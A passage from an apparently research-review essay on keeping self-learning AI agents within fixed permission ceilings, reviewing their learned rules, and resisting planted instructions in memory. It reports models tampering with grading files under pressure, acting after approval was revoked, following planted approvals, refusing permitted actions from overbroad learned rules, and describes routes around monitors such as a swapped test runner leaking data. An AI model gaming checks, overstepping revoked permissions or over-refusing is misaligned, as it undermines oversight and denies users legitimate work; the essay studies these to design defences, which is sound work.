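A newly learned rule is also such a change, because it affects how the agent chooses later actions. If the envelope excludes memory updates, the agent loses its grant whenever it learns something. A developer who wants the agent to learn must therefore allow ordinary updates, and then only the ceiling limits what a bad rule can lead the agent to do.

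Zhang and Zhang prove that, under four conditions, no change to the agent can produce a protected effect outside the ceilings that users have issued. Every protected effect must pass through the monitor, and the agent must be unable to alter the monitor. Any permissions that the agent passes to helpers must also stay within a user's ceiling. Finally, the request that the monitor examines must cover everything the action really does. For an action $a$ in state $S_t$, the proof is a chain of inclusions:

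$$\text{Eff}(S_t, a) \subseteq \text{Req}(a) \subseteq P_t \subseteq B$$

Every real effect is a requested effect, the monitor allows only requests within the active set, and the active set lies within the ceiling.

The first link is the easiest to break. Suppose someone replaces the program that runs the tests with one that also sends the results to an outside service, and the monitor does not detect the change. When the agent requests permission to run the tests, the monitor correctly applies its rules and allows them, and data leaves the company's network. This will happen every time the agent runs the tests.

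### Why good performance cannot raise the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang reject a permission ceiling that rises with experience because the agent produces much of the evidence for raising it. An agent that seeks more permissions, or that somebody has manipulated into seeking them, can choose easy changes and present the passing builds as evidence. Even an honest record shows only how the agent behaved in the cases it met, so forty safe deployments do not show that it would resist an instruction hidden in a web page.

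If the agent can meet every evidence condition through its own actions, the only security guarantee is that it will stay within the ceiling, however small the active set is today. In the example, the developer has to assume from the first day that a manipulated agent could publish to the test site. Keeping "preview" inactive until ten builds have passed still reduces accidents, because an agent that can't yet build the documentation reliably has less opportunity to publish something broken.

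A stronger guarantee needs a condition the agent cannot bring about, such as a new signature from a person, an evaluation that someone else runs, or a calendar date. If every route to "preview" requires the developer's signature, a manipulated agent cannot reach it by passing builds.

Guidance for companies often recommends giving agents more autonomy as they prove themselves. Zhang and Zhang accept this as long as the agent's autonomy stays below a fixed ceiling. But if good performance can eventually remove the last limit, the company can guarantee only what would hold at the highest stage the agent could reach through its own conduct, even if the agent is at a lower stage now.

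In their model, the set of active permissions is also likely to grow to the ceiling and stay there, which works against the user. The software may drop permissions at any time, but nothing forces it to, and evidence that once justified a permission does not go away. They suggest dropping any permission the agent has not used for a certain number of steps. This reduces accidents but does not improve the security guarantee, because the agent can earn the permission back the same way as before.

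### A bound that does not depend on what the agent learned

In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) start from the same division between learning and permission, and ask how likely an agent is to ever exceed its ceiling. The operator writes down the agent's task, prohibitions and ceiling. Each time the agent starts, the software computes a short digital fingerprint of this text so anyone can check that it is unchanged. The fingerprint excludes the agent's memory, skills and weights, which may change freely. The agent can tighten its own limits, but only an update with the operator's digital signature can loosen them.

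Their main theorem concerns a run in which the permission check makes $n$ decisions:

$$\Pr(E_t \not\subseteq B \text{ for some } t \le n) \le p_{\text{judge}}(n) + p_{\text{bypass}} + p_{\text{swap}}$$

$E_t$ denotes the actual effects of the agent's action $t$, $B$ is again the ceiling, and $\not\subseteq$ means "is not within". The left side is the probability that at least one action in the run exceeds the ceiling. On the right, $p_{\text{judge}}(n)$ is the probability that the software judges some effect to be smaller than it is. The second term covers faults that let an action bypass the check, and the third covers someone replacing the operator's text without changing the fingerprint.

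The theorem assumes that the parts of the agent that learn cannot write to the ceiling, the signature store or the check's code. It also assumes that every action passes through the check, except for the bypasses counted in $p_{\text{bypass}}$, and that the software never underestimates an effect, except for the mistakes counted in $p_{\text{judge}}(n)$.

No term on the right-hand side measures the quality of the agent's rules. Suppose the agent wrongly concludes that documentation may always go live without approval, and so proposes a deployment after every edit. This rule affects only what the agent proposes. The check still compares each deployment with the same ceiling and refuses it, so the agent can make unwanted proposals but cannot deploy. An action can exceed the ceiling only if the software misjudges its effect, the action bypasses the check, or someone has replaced the ceiling.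 The result follows from a union bound, which adds the probabilities of these three failures.

A bad rule could still do harm in practice if the value used for $p_{\text{judge}}(n)$ is too low. The theorem needs a value that holds whatever the agent proposes, but an engineer might measure the error rate only on ordinary proposals. That figure may be too low for an agent whose rule keeps leading it to an unusual kind of action that the software misjudges. Small error rates also add up. If the software wrongly allowed one proposal in 10,000, independently each time, a run of 1,000 proposals would have about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one such mistake.

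### Skills that are safe only separately

A second theorem extends the result to an agent that keeps writing new skills and combining them. Two skills may each be within the ceiling while their combination is not. For example, the documentation agent may have one skill that reads a configuration file containing a secret key, and another that sends pages to an outside translation service. The operator allows both, but the agent could send the key to the translation service by using them in sequence.

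A check that only looks up the names of the two skills finds both on the list and allows the sequence. Qin and colleagues instead define the effect of a sequence as

$$E_{1,2} = E_1 \cup E_2 \cup I_{1,2}$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the effects of each step on its own, and $I_{1,2}$ stands for any effect that arises only because the two steps interact. In this case, $I_{1,2}$ is the flow of secret data to an outside service. The operator allowed reading the file and sending pages, but not this flow, so the check refuses the combination. It can do so only if the software notices every such interaction, or at least errs on the side of assuming one. Zhang and Zhang's theorem does not cover this case. It treats reading and sending as two separate effects, and they state that keeping secrets requires a further mechanism to track where information goes.

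### What the experiments add

Qin and colleagues tested their check with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The agents had to repair software in a sandbox, and the researchers kept telling them that their repair was still failing. Without the check, Qwen tried to change the files that graded its work in 31% of runs and Mistral in 27%. On the task where each model did this most, it tried in all 12 runs. With the check, none of these changes went through.

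That zero is less informative than it looks, because the same software decided which effects to forbid and which to count as violations. The experiment confirms that the check blocks the effects it detects. The variation between tasks is more useful. The same models rarely or never touched the grading files on tasks they could solve honestly, so an operator who had watched an agent only on easy tasks would have had no warning of what it might do on harder ones.

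The check did not noticeably reduce the agents' success. On one task, Qwen made a proper repair in all 12 runs with the check and in 9 of 12 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. On the tasks with the most tampering, neither model made a proper repair, with or without the check.

### Labelling memories by what they may do

The permission check leaves the agent's memory as it is and judges only the actions that result. Another approach is to label each memory with the uses it can support. *SAFE-Mem* places every stored claim on its scale from description to permission twice, once for the kind of claim it is and once for its authority, the strongest kind that its source could establish. The claim then counts as the lower of the two:

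$$\lambda(c) = \min(\kappa(c), \alpha(c))$$

where $\kappa(c)$ is the kind of claim $c$ and $\alpha(c)$ the authority of its source.

| Stored claim | Kind | Authority of source | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page states that documentation may go live without review | Permission | Description | Description |
| The developer mentions that a colleague likes short pages | Description | Permission | Description |
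| The developer replies, "go ahead, no need to check with me" | Permission | Permission | Permission |

*SAFE-Mem* lets the agent report what the web page stated, but not treat the statement as the developer's permission. In a benchmark where outsiders planted false approvals and preferences in documents that the agent read, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6-terra. A competing defence that withheld everything derived from outside documents had a similar attack success rate (2.7%), but the agent then answered only 9.6% of the requests for things users had asked it to remember, compared with 86.3% under *SAFE-Mem*.

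In another test, several users shared a memory of patient records, and one of them planted misleading entries. The agent drafted code for the wrong patient in 72.4% of the affected questions, but *SAFE-Mem* blocked every attempt to run this code by checking the source of each patient number. The planted entries still influenced what the agent proposed, but could not make it open the wrong record.

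The third row of the table is a problem for the running example. The developer did say those words, so they carry the highest authority. If a model turns them into "the agent may deploy documentation without asking", using only the developer's message, the broader claim gets the same authority. *SAFE-Mem* has a scope label, but it records whose affairs the claim covers, not which occasions. If the build log was also in view when the model wrote the claim, the claim drops to a description, because it takes the authority of its weakest source. The design was built to stop outsiders from using a principal's authority, and it does much less to stop an agent from exaggerating what its own principal said.

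*CORTEX* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2026) instead uses a registry for the documents that currently govern the work, each listed with its version, scope and dates. A separate store holds the agent's experience, and each entry records which document versions it depended on. When a document changes, the software flags every entry that relied on the old version. These entries stay on file, but the agent may not present their conclusions as current until they have been rechecked.

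On the documentation project, the registry would hold the team's deployment policy, and the store of experience would hold the forty safe deployments. If the team starts to require a second reviewer, the new policy applies at once, and the agent cannot cite last month's deployments to get round it. The agent also cannot broaden the policy by summarising it badly, because the permission check reads the registry, not the summary.

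Even when nothing has changed, stored experience does not authorise a new action. Keerthana and Gupta prove that an agent may reuse an old conclusion if the facts, documents and tools all match exactly, but they exclude actions with side effects from that result. Before such an action, the agent must check its permission again and ensure that a retry does not repeat the action. The proof covers only changes that somebody has entered in the registry. If the team announces the second reviewer in a meeting and nobody updates the document, *CORTEX* will keep applying the old policy. Keerthana and Gupta tested exact reuse on 1,000 synthetic cases, in which no agent took real actions.

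### When a permission ends before the agent acts

Even a correct permission can expire after the agent reads it but before the action takes effect. Suppose the developer approves a new tutorial for deployment and the agent starts a long build. The developer then notices a mistake and withdraws the approval. The tutorial has not changed, so a check that compares only its version passes, and the page goes live.

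*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service checks the permission in the same indivisible step that makes the change permanent. The change goes through only if there is a live approval for exactly this action, the facts it depended on still hold, any earlier steps have finished, and the agent is still entitled to use its chosen route.

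All of this evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose the developer approves version 7 of the tutorial. The tutorial then moves to version 8, which the developer approves and later rejects. The first approval is still live, but it was for version 7. The second matches the current version, but the developer has withdrawn it. A service that checks each requirement separately finds one live approval and one approval for the current version, and deploys a page that nobody currently approves. In symbols, where $J$ is an approval with its supporting evidence and $s$ is one of the requirements, the service needs

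$$\exists J\ \forall s : J \text{ meets } s \qquad \text{and not just} \qquad \forall s\ \exists J : J \text{ meets } s$$

Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories describing such failures in three agent products, all since fixed. In 12 of them, an approval did not cover the action the software carried out. In the other five, an approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

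In one experiment, GPT, Fable and Sonnet models fixed bugs and then tried to publish the result to a live system after Santos-Grueiro had revoked their approval for it. A service that checked only the version accepted all 12 attempts, while one with commit-time authorization accepted none. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agents published to a test system, for which they had separate permission. The instructions had named this alternative, so the result does not show that agents would find one for themselves.

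Telling the agent that a permission has been revoked helps, but it does not replace the check. In 18 tasks, a timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by the same three models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five models mostly went ahead with the unauthorised action, even when they could have looked up the change.

Permissions are also harder to track when one party can pass them to another. Suppose a company lets the developer deploy documentation, and the developer passes this permission to the agent. When the developer leaves the project, the company withdraws the developer's permission, and the agent should lose its own unless the company had also given it permission directly. The second source keeps the permission in force, just as a second justification in Doyle's truth maintenance system keeps a belief "in". A list of who may deploy isn't enough to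 tell these cases apart, because it is the same in both until the developer leaves.

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, work out how much a system has to remember in order to get such cases right. With $N$ agents below the company, they construct at least

$$2^{N(N-1)/2}$$

histories in which everyone has the same permissions now, and could pass them to the same people, but in which some later series of changes would lead to different outcomes. For ten agents, that is about 35 trillion histories. Ordinary software can still distinguish them easily, because it only has to record which of 45 optional grants exist, and that takes 45 bits. An agent that summarises its history as "the agent may deploy documentation" has thrown all of this away.

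Choi and colleagues then tested language models on pairs of such histories, counting a pair as right only if the model answered correctly for both. Four open models that read only a short extract of the events got at most two of 16 pairs right. When a trusted program also supplied the correct decision for the case at hand, they got 15 or 16. Supplying the decision makes the question easy, so the second result shows only that the models could use a reliable answer when given one. In separate tests, models sometimes kept an adequate record and still answered wrongly from it. It is safer to let software keep the record of grants and make the decision.

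An agent's permissions may also need to shrink when nobody has withdrawn them. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes an agent's current permissions depend on evidence that they are still justified, up to a ceiling set by the principal. The evidence must be valid and apply to present conditions. For example, a company may have tested a trading agent in calm markets. After a crash, the test results are still valid but no longer apply to the conditions the agent faces. The system can then lower the agent's trading limits, require a person's approval, or restrict the agent to making recommendations. With new evidence, the system can restore the permissions up to the ceiling.

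This creates pressure to reduce an agent's permissions, which Zhang and Zhang's model lacks. If the documentation team switches to a new build tool, the agent's ten passing builds no longer count, and it loses access to the test site until it has passed builds under the new tool. The switch would also demote the documentation rule. Shajari likewise holds that learning can prompt a review of an agent's permissions but can never grant them.

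Each change in permissions also gets a new number. If an agent places an order under number 41 and its limits fall before the order leaves the queue, the number becomes 42 and the system rejects the order as out of date. Shajari tested the design with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker. The tests show that the software follows its rules in one field, but not that the evidence it relies on would predict safe behaviour.

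### What a fixed ceiling cannot do

All these guarantees depend on software that can determine what an action will do. Qin and colleagues worked with file operations, where the software can identify which file an action touches, and they acknowledge that nobody can build software that fully determines the effects of arbitrary actions. Once an agent can run any program, predicting all of the program's effects is at least as hard as the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. The software therefore has to overestimate the effects of actions, and will refuse some harmless ones.

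Even the documentation project has this problem. The installation guide contains code samples, and if the build runs them as tests, an agent with permission to edit and build can run any code on the build server. No check can reliably judge every sample in advance. The team can instead remove the server's network access and deployment keys so that no sample can deploy anything. The ceiling then depends on how the server is set up, which is easier to inspect than the effects of unknown code.

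Individually harmless changes can also be harmful in combination. Zhang and Zhang give the example of an agent that installs a software package and later edits a configuration file. The envelope allows both changes, but together they may open a connection to the internet. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and regard it as the main open problem in their model.

A ceiling doesn't prevent harm from actions it allows. An agent with permission to edit the installation guide can write a wrong command that deletes a customer's data, and neither theorem covers how well the agent does its work. In Liang and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.6 applied the $1.2 million payment configuration at the user's request. A ceiling that allowed payments of any size would have permitted this. A ceiling that allowed only payments up to $1,000, or only payments to verified accounts, would have stopped it,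 but someone would have had to think of that limit beforehand. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing a ceiling.

A permission ceiling also doesn't help when a bad rule makes the agent too cautious. Qin and colleagues had models write their own principle from a record of refused actions, then offered them new actions, some forbidden and some that looked similar but were permitted. Mistral's principle lowered its rate of forbidden choices from 86% to 11%, but the model also avoided 26% of the permitted actions. A general reminder to be careful caused no needless refusals. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made no mistakes of either kind, with or without a principle, so the test was probably too easy to show whether stronger models have the same weakness.

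An agent that has learned "changes to the API reference always fail" may stop proposing corrections to that page, although it has permission to make them. The permission check can't fix this because it applies only to proposals the agent makes. Only revising the rule can help, so what the agent has learned still needs to be challenged and narrowed even when its permissions are fixed.

The most practical objection is that narrow grants bring back the constant questions the developer wanted to avoid. Zhang and Zhang propose setting a ceiling somewhat above what the agent needs today, so that it can gain permissions based on evidence without asking, and listing in the envelope the changes that should not interrupt the work. Both measures reduce the number of questions but give up some protection, because a higher ceiling allows more harm and a wider envelope lets a more altered agent keep its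 old grant. At the other extreme, a system that cancelled the grant after any change to the agent's stored data would interrupt the developer every time the agent wrote a note.

It is not known how many questions a sensible setting would leave. Zhang and Zhang propose measuring how often harmless changes suspend a grant and how often users have to renew one, but they have not run that study.

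## Who should be able to challenge or change a learned rule?

The permission check can block some of the actions a bad rule leads to, but the rule stays wrong until someone changes it. On the documentation project, that job could go to the agent, a second model that acts as curator, the developer who works with the agent, or a rule owner (a person the company makes responsible for the rules its agents share).

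| Candidate | What it can know | What may bias it | What its review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Every step and result of its own tasks | Ratings that reward finished work | Very little |
| A curator model | The evidence for all the rules together | Instructions about how many rules to keep | A few calls to a model |
| The developer | What they wanted, and whether the result was any good | The wish to finish and to avoid questions | Attention, every time |
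| A rule owner | Company policy, and accidents in other teams | Blame for accidents, but seldom for slow work | Delay, and time spent learning the case |

The agent is often the first to learn that something is wrong. For example, it may see a build fail while the developer is in a meeting. But an agent that repeats whatever earned high ratings, as the agents in Shao and colleagues' tests did, could easily come to treat a rule to stop and ask as outdated.

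A curator costs little to run and can notice when two rules conflict, but it usually has no information that the agent lacked. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about automated code review. Reviewers that share the same requirements and the same picture of the environment may examine the code more thoroughly, but they add no evidence that either is right. If the build server has been skipping the documentation folder, the agent and the curator both see a log of passing builds.

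The developer can supply evidence from outside the log, but people often find it easier to judge a particular result than to state the general rule behind their judgement. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of someone who realises only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund that refunds need human approval. A developer's correction therefore tends to come late and concern one case, and somebody still has to work out which other cases it applies to.

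A rule's owner may know why a restriction exists when nobody on the project does. But sending every change to the owner would be slow, and the owner may know little about this build. Krentsel and colleagues propose keeping accountable people in charge of consequential decisions, letting them delegate routine ones within limits, and reviewing riskier decisions more thoroughly.

None of this has to limit who may challenge a rule, because a challenge only triggers a review. A system can accept one from anybody, including the agent. An earlier model from multi-agent systems research, agent-requested norm revision (AAMAS 2023), has agents ask for changes to the norms that govern them. But anyone who can reach a channel for revising rules can also abuse it.

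### Adding a restriction and removing one

How much review a change needs depends on its direction. Let $L$ be the agent's learned rules, $A(L)$ the actions it would take under them if nothing stopped it, and $B$ the effect ceiling. The actions that can really happen are those in both sets. A new restriction $r$ normally makes that overlap smaller, or leaves it as it was:

$$A(L \cup \{r\}) \cap B \subseteq A(L) \cap B$$

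Retiring $r$ reverses this. The ceiling stays the same and nobody has granted a new permission, but the agent may now do things it used to hold back from.

Suppose the developer gives the agent standing permission to deploy documentation changes. An edit to the API reference then breaks the build, and the agent writes a restriction requiring a trial build before it deploys a change to a generated page. The software can apply this restriction immediately, because if it turns out to be unnecessary, the team loses only a few minutes per change.

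Some added restrictions do much more harm. "Do not edit generated pages" would end all corrections to the API reference, and the developer might not notice that the agent had stopped proposing them. An automatic restriction should therefore have a review date and a list of the work it has held up.

Six months later, the agent has run 40 trial builds. It observes that no deployment of a generated page has failed and proposes to retire the restriction. This evidence is misleading, because the restriction may be why nothing failed. A reviewer needs to know how many of the trial builds failed. If five of them caught a broken page, the restriction kept those pages from being deployed.

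Even if none failed, the true failure rate could still be about 7%, at 95% confidence. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a broken page would harm the company's customers. The developer or the rule owner can judge that, but the information isn't in the build log. Either of them could also approve a smaller change, such as dropping the trial build for the list of commands and keeping it for the API reference.

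A system cannot sort changes into these two kinds by their wording. "Never interrupt the developer during a release" sounds like a restriction, but it removes a question that might have stopped a bad deployment. Replacing a strict rule with a looser one also makes the agent bolder, even if the log calls it an update. The test is whether the agent could now take an action or skip a check that the old rules would have prevented. If so, someone other than the agent should approve the change, though this approval can be less formal than the operator's signature required to raise the ceiling.

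### How a user's correction becomes a rule

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the user most of the control over learned rules. The system adds a layer to an existing coding agent and turns the user's corrections into lasting rules without changing the agent's model.

A language model first looks for a possible correction in the user's latest message. If it finds one, it reads the recent conversation to work out what the user meant. It then decides whether the correction should last and where it applies. For example, "In this project, do not add new dependencies" produces a rule for the project even if the user says it only once, but "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" produces no rule because it covers only one task. If the model cannot determine the scope, it creates no rule.

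Before saving anything, the system compares the correction with its existing rules. It may keep, revise, replace or split an old rule, or add a new one. It stores each exception with the rule it modifies, and each rule with the feedback that supports it. Every change must be based on the user's own words.

The developer's "go ahead, no need to check with me" does not mention any later occasion, so a system that followed these principles should not turn it into a standing rule. In a test with 192 instructions, the model rejected all 48 that applied to a single task, put off all 24 that might be reusable but did not make clear when they applied, and accepted 113 of the 120 that should last. That is far more careful than the note-taking in Liang and colleagues' study, but Zhou and colleagues do not report a test on remarks that waive confirmation, the kind that misled the models in Liang's study.

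Once a rule exists, another step decides how the system will use it:

| What the system can establish | What happens | Example from the documentation project |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is global, has no exceptions, and software can test it directly | Software checks it | Keep replies under 200 words |
| Testing the rule takes some interpretation | A language model checks it against stated criteria | Keep the reason for each warning when rewording it |
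| The rule is clear, but no check proves reliable | The agent reads it as guidance | Prefer examples that a beginner would recognise |
| The meaning remains unclear | The rule stays inactive, and the agent never sees it | Be more careful with the guide |

A check must pass a trial before the system uses it. The system writes three to nine example cases, and a separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers. If the labels disagree, or the check gives a wrong result on any example, the system has up to three rounds to produce a better version. If none of them passes, the rule remains guidance or becomes inactive.

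During a later task, a failed check can block an action or send a draft back for revision. The agent may appeal once per reply by offering evidence, and another model call reviews the appeal. If the appeal succeeds, the ruling applies only to that reply as written, so the agent can dispute how a rule applies to its work but can't change the stored rule.

The system removes a requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it. "Be detailed this time" overrides a rule about short answers for one task, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes the rule. This prevents an agent from dropping restrictions that get in its way, but a rule the user has forgotten can stay in force indefinitely. In 16 test cases from real correction logs, the system chose the right kind of update 15 times, and in 13 of those it also found the right rule. The kinds of case that Zhou and colleagues list do not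 include retractions.

The main experiments measured how often agents broke preferences they should have learned. Three simulated users corrected the agents during practice tasks. The researchers then froze what the agents had learned and gave them new tasks without corrections. ClawArena tasks involve projects whose files change as the work proceeds, and MemoryArena tasks involve planning group trips. The table shows the share of questions on which the agent broke at least one preference. PGMem is the best competing memory system.

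| Benchmark and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as text only | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
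| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

On the travel tasks, well-scoped rules in plain text accounted for almost all of the reduction. On ClawArena, the checks added a further reduction of 15 or 16 percentage points. Task success hardly changed.

The evaluation probably overstates how well the full system works, because the same model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the final answers. The scoring did not reveal which method had produced an answer, but agents with TellOnce had already revised their work to satisfy that model's interpretation of a preference. A smaller test replaced the simulated users with 29 preferences drawn from one person's real corrections. Agents satisfied 54.0% of them when given the relevant rules as text and 70.1% when the rules came with criteria for checking.

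### When the agent reinterprets its own policy

TellOnce learns how a user wants the work done, whereas *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent refine its understanding of what the organisation permits. Written policies often fail to say what their writers meant, so a tester tries the agent before release and points out where it followed the text but not the intention. A second model then revises the agent's stored interpretation.

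They treat a policy as a function that returns "permit" or "deny" for an action $a$ in a situation $\sigma$. The written policy $\pi_{\text{spec}}$ has a gap wherever it disagrees with the policy the organisation really wants, $\pi_{\text{req}}$:

$$\text{Gap} = \{(\sigma, a) : \pi_{\text{spec}}(\sigma, a) \neq \pi_{\text{req}}(\sigma, a)\}$$

Closing a gap between the text and what the organisation wants loosens the agent's rules if the text is too strict, and tightens them if it is too permissive. In all four gaps in the experiments, the text was too strict. One airline rule, for example, offered compensation for a delay only to customers who wanted to change or cancel their booking, when the airline meant to offer it to other eligible customers too. The results therefore show that an agent can learn to do more than the text allows, but not that it can recognise when a written permission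 is too broad.

On new airline tasks involving the same gaps, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 1% of the time without memory, 74% with PolicyBank, and 90% with a human-written clarification. Without the tester's explanations, when the feedback was only pass or fail, success with PolicyBank fell to 31%, and the agent almost never succeeded repeatedly at the same task. Each group of new tasks came right after the one that had revealed the gap, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a revision holds up over time.

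One revision made a rule too broad. The policy promised a refund to insured customers who cancelled for health or weather reasons. After feedback that this was too narrow, the system broadened the rule, and the agent then allowed a cancellation it should have refused. Further feedback led to a distinction between unforeseen and voluntary reasons. Yet the clarification that Choi and colleagues wrote for this clause accepts any reason the customer states, so it is not clear that the agent settled on the right boundary. The mistake cost nothing in testing, but with real customers the company would have paid refunds until somebody noticed, and customers have little reason to report a refund they didn't deserve.

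So PolicyBank lets learning change what an agent treats as allowed. If no separate software enforces the policy, the agent's interpretation determines which actions it takes. Choi and colleagues describe PolicyBank as a complement to such enforcement. A company could also treat each revision as a proposal. The entries state when a rule applies, what to verify and who is eligible, so the owner of the refund policy could read and approve the new version before the agent used it.

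*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also stores lessons about permission, but is designed to stop the agent from treating them as permission. After each task, a model may update five sets of files: general safety instructions, lessons from experience, procedures, lessons about authorisation, and a policy for interpreting a guard, which is a separate model that judges whether an action looks dangerous. A typical lesson about authorisation is to verify that the user's own request, not a document the agent has read, justifies an action. The agent's instructions state that these files "do not grant new authorization".

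Many of the lessons add restrictions. In one task, a user reported power cuts in the north of a city. The agent noted that it did not know which grid served that area, then picked one and acted anyway. The system stored a lesson that the agent should not change critical infrastructure while it has such a doubt. If that lesson is too broad, the agent asks an unnecessary question.

Other parts of the system can make the agent less cautious. A revised guard policy can change how much a warning counts, and the system also retrains the guard's weights on past cases. If the guard stops classifying an action as unsafe, the system may allow an action it would previously have withheld. The updating model is instructed to change the guard policy rarely and never to teach the agent how to evade a safety mechanism. But the software that validates an update checks only its structure and does not replay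 any tasks. Unless a fixed limit still blocks actions that the guard allows, learning can therefore change which actions go ahead, regardless of what is written in the files about authorisation.

The benefits were large but uneven. Over a stream of 1,024 tasks, unsafe outcomes fell from 28.4% with everything fixed to 14.0% with the full system, and task success rose from 43.8% to 76.1%. On 200 new tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions, the learned files lowered unsafe outcomes from 20% to zero. On 100 new tasks about ordinary safety, unsafe outcomes rose from 17% to 23%, and success fell from 73% to 67%. These worse results could be chance with so few tasks, but they are a reason to test a lesson on unrelated work before trusting it. Cheng and colleagues also relied on the benchmarks' official verdicts after every task. In a company, whoever supplied those verdicts would have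 a lot of control over what the agents learned.

### Looking after the rules

All these systems add rules more readily than people review them. The pipeline in *Admitted Is Not Effective*, for example, more than doubled its list in ten rounds. A long list makes the right rule harder to find. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged TellOnce's library from 47 rules to 497, it selected 80.0% of the rules relevant to a task, down from 93.3%, and 70.2% of the rules it selected were relevant, down from 84.8%.

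Builders of rule-based expert systems had similar trouble decades ago. In response, Compton and Jansen's ripple-down rules store the case that prompted each rule. The rules are still hard to maintain if the person who understood those cases has left and nobody has taken over.

Krentsel and colleagues propose a record that would help. For software that agents write, they recommend linking the claim that it is fit for use to its evidence, assumptions, approved scope and owners, and to the conditions that would invalidate it. The same entries suit a learned rule:

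| Entry | For the restriction on generated pages |
|---|---|
| Rule | Run a trial build before deploying |
| Evidence | The broken API reference and the results of 40 trial builds |
| Scope | Generated pages in this project, under the current build |
| Owner | The lead writer of the documentation |
| Review when | The build tool or the page generator changes, or a year passes |

The last entry saves the owner from rereading every rule each month, because software can detect a new build tool and raise the challenge. Turning one repair into a general safeguard is harder, and Krentsel and colleagues list it as an open problem.

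Rules that several people and agents share need shared storage as well as an owner. In *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that learns from a failure never to copy one service's test configuration to the live system. If the lesson is stored only in one developer's local memory, colleagues' agents cannot use it, the team cannot correct it, and it is lost when that developer switches tools. Jayaram and colleagues argue that companies should run memory as a shared layer beneath all their agents, as they do with databases.

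In such a layer, one agent may record a repair, another agent a better repair, a user a preference, and the organisation a policy. A database can store all four, but it does not determine which prevails when they conflict. Jayaram and colleagues want the layer to resolve such conflicts before a new entry influences any agent, by merging the entry with an existing one, replacing an older one with it, setting it aside or rejecting it. They also want the layer to control who may create, approve, edit, share, expire or delete each kind of entry. Lessons would stay private until someone deliberately published them, because a rule that suits one team's build may be wrong for another's. Their software implements only part of this design.

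Current coding agents offer simpler controls, mostly settings that turn memory off and ways to delete single entries. A fixed lifetime, such as GitHub's 28 days, removes old build commands, but it would also remove a restriction without review. Developers who use two of these products on the same project may have to make the same correction twice because each product keeps its own memory.

The response to an overdue review should depend on whether the rule restricts the agent or lets it skip a step. If the lead writer has left and nobody has reviewed the trial-build restriction, keeping it is the safer default, because at worst the agent runs some unnecessary builds. A rule such as "hand-written pages need no trial build" is better demoted until someone rechecks the evidence.
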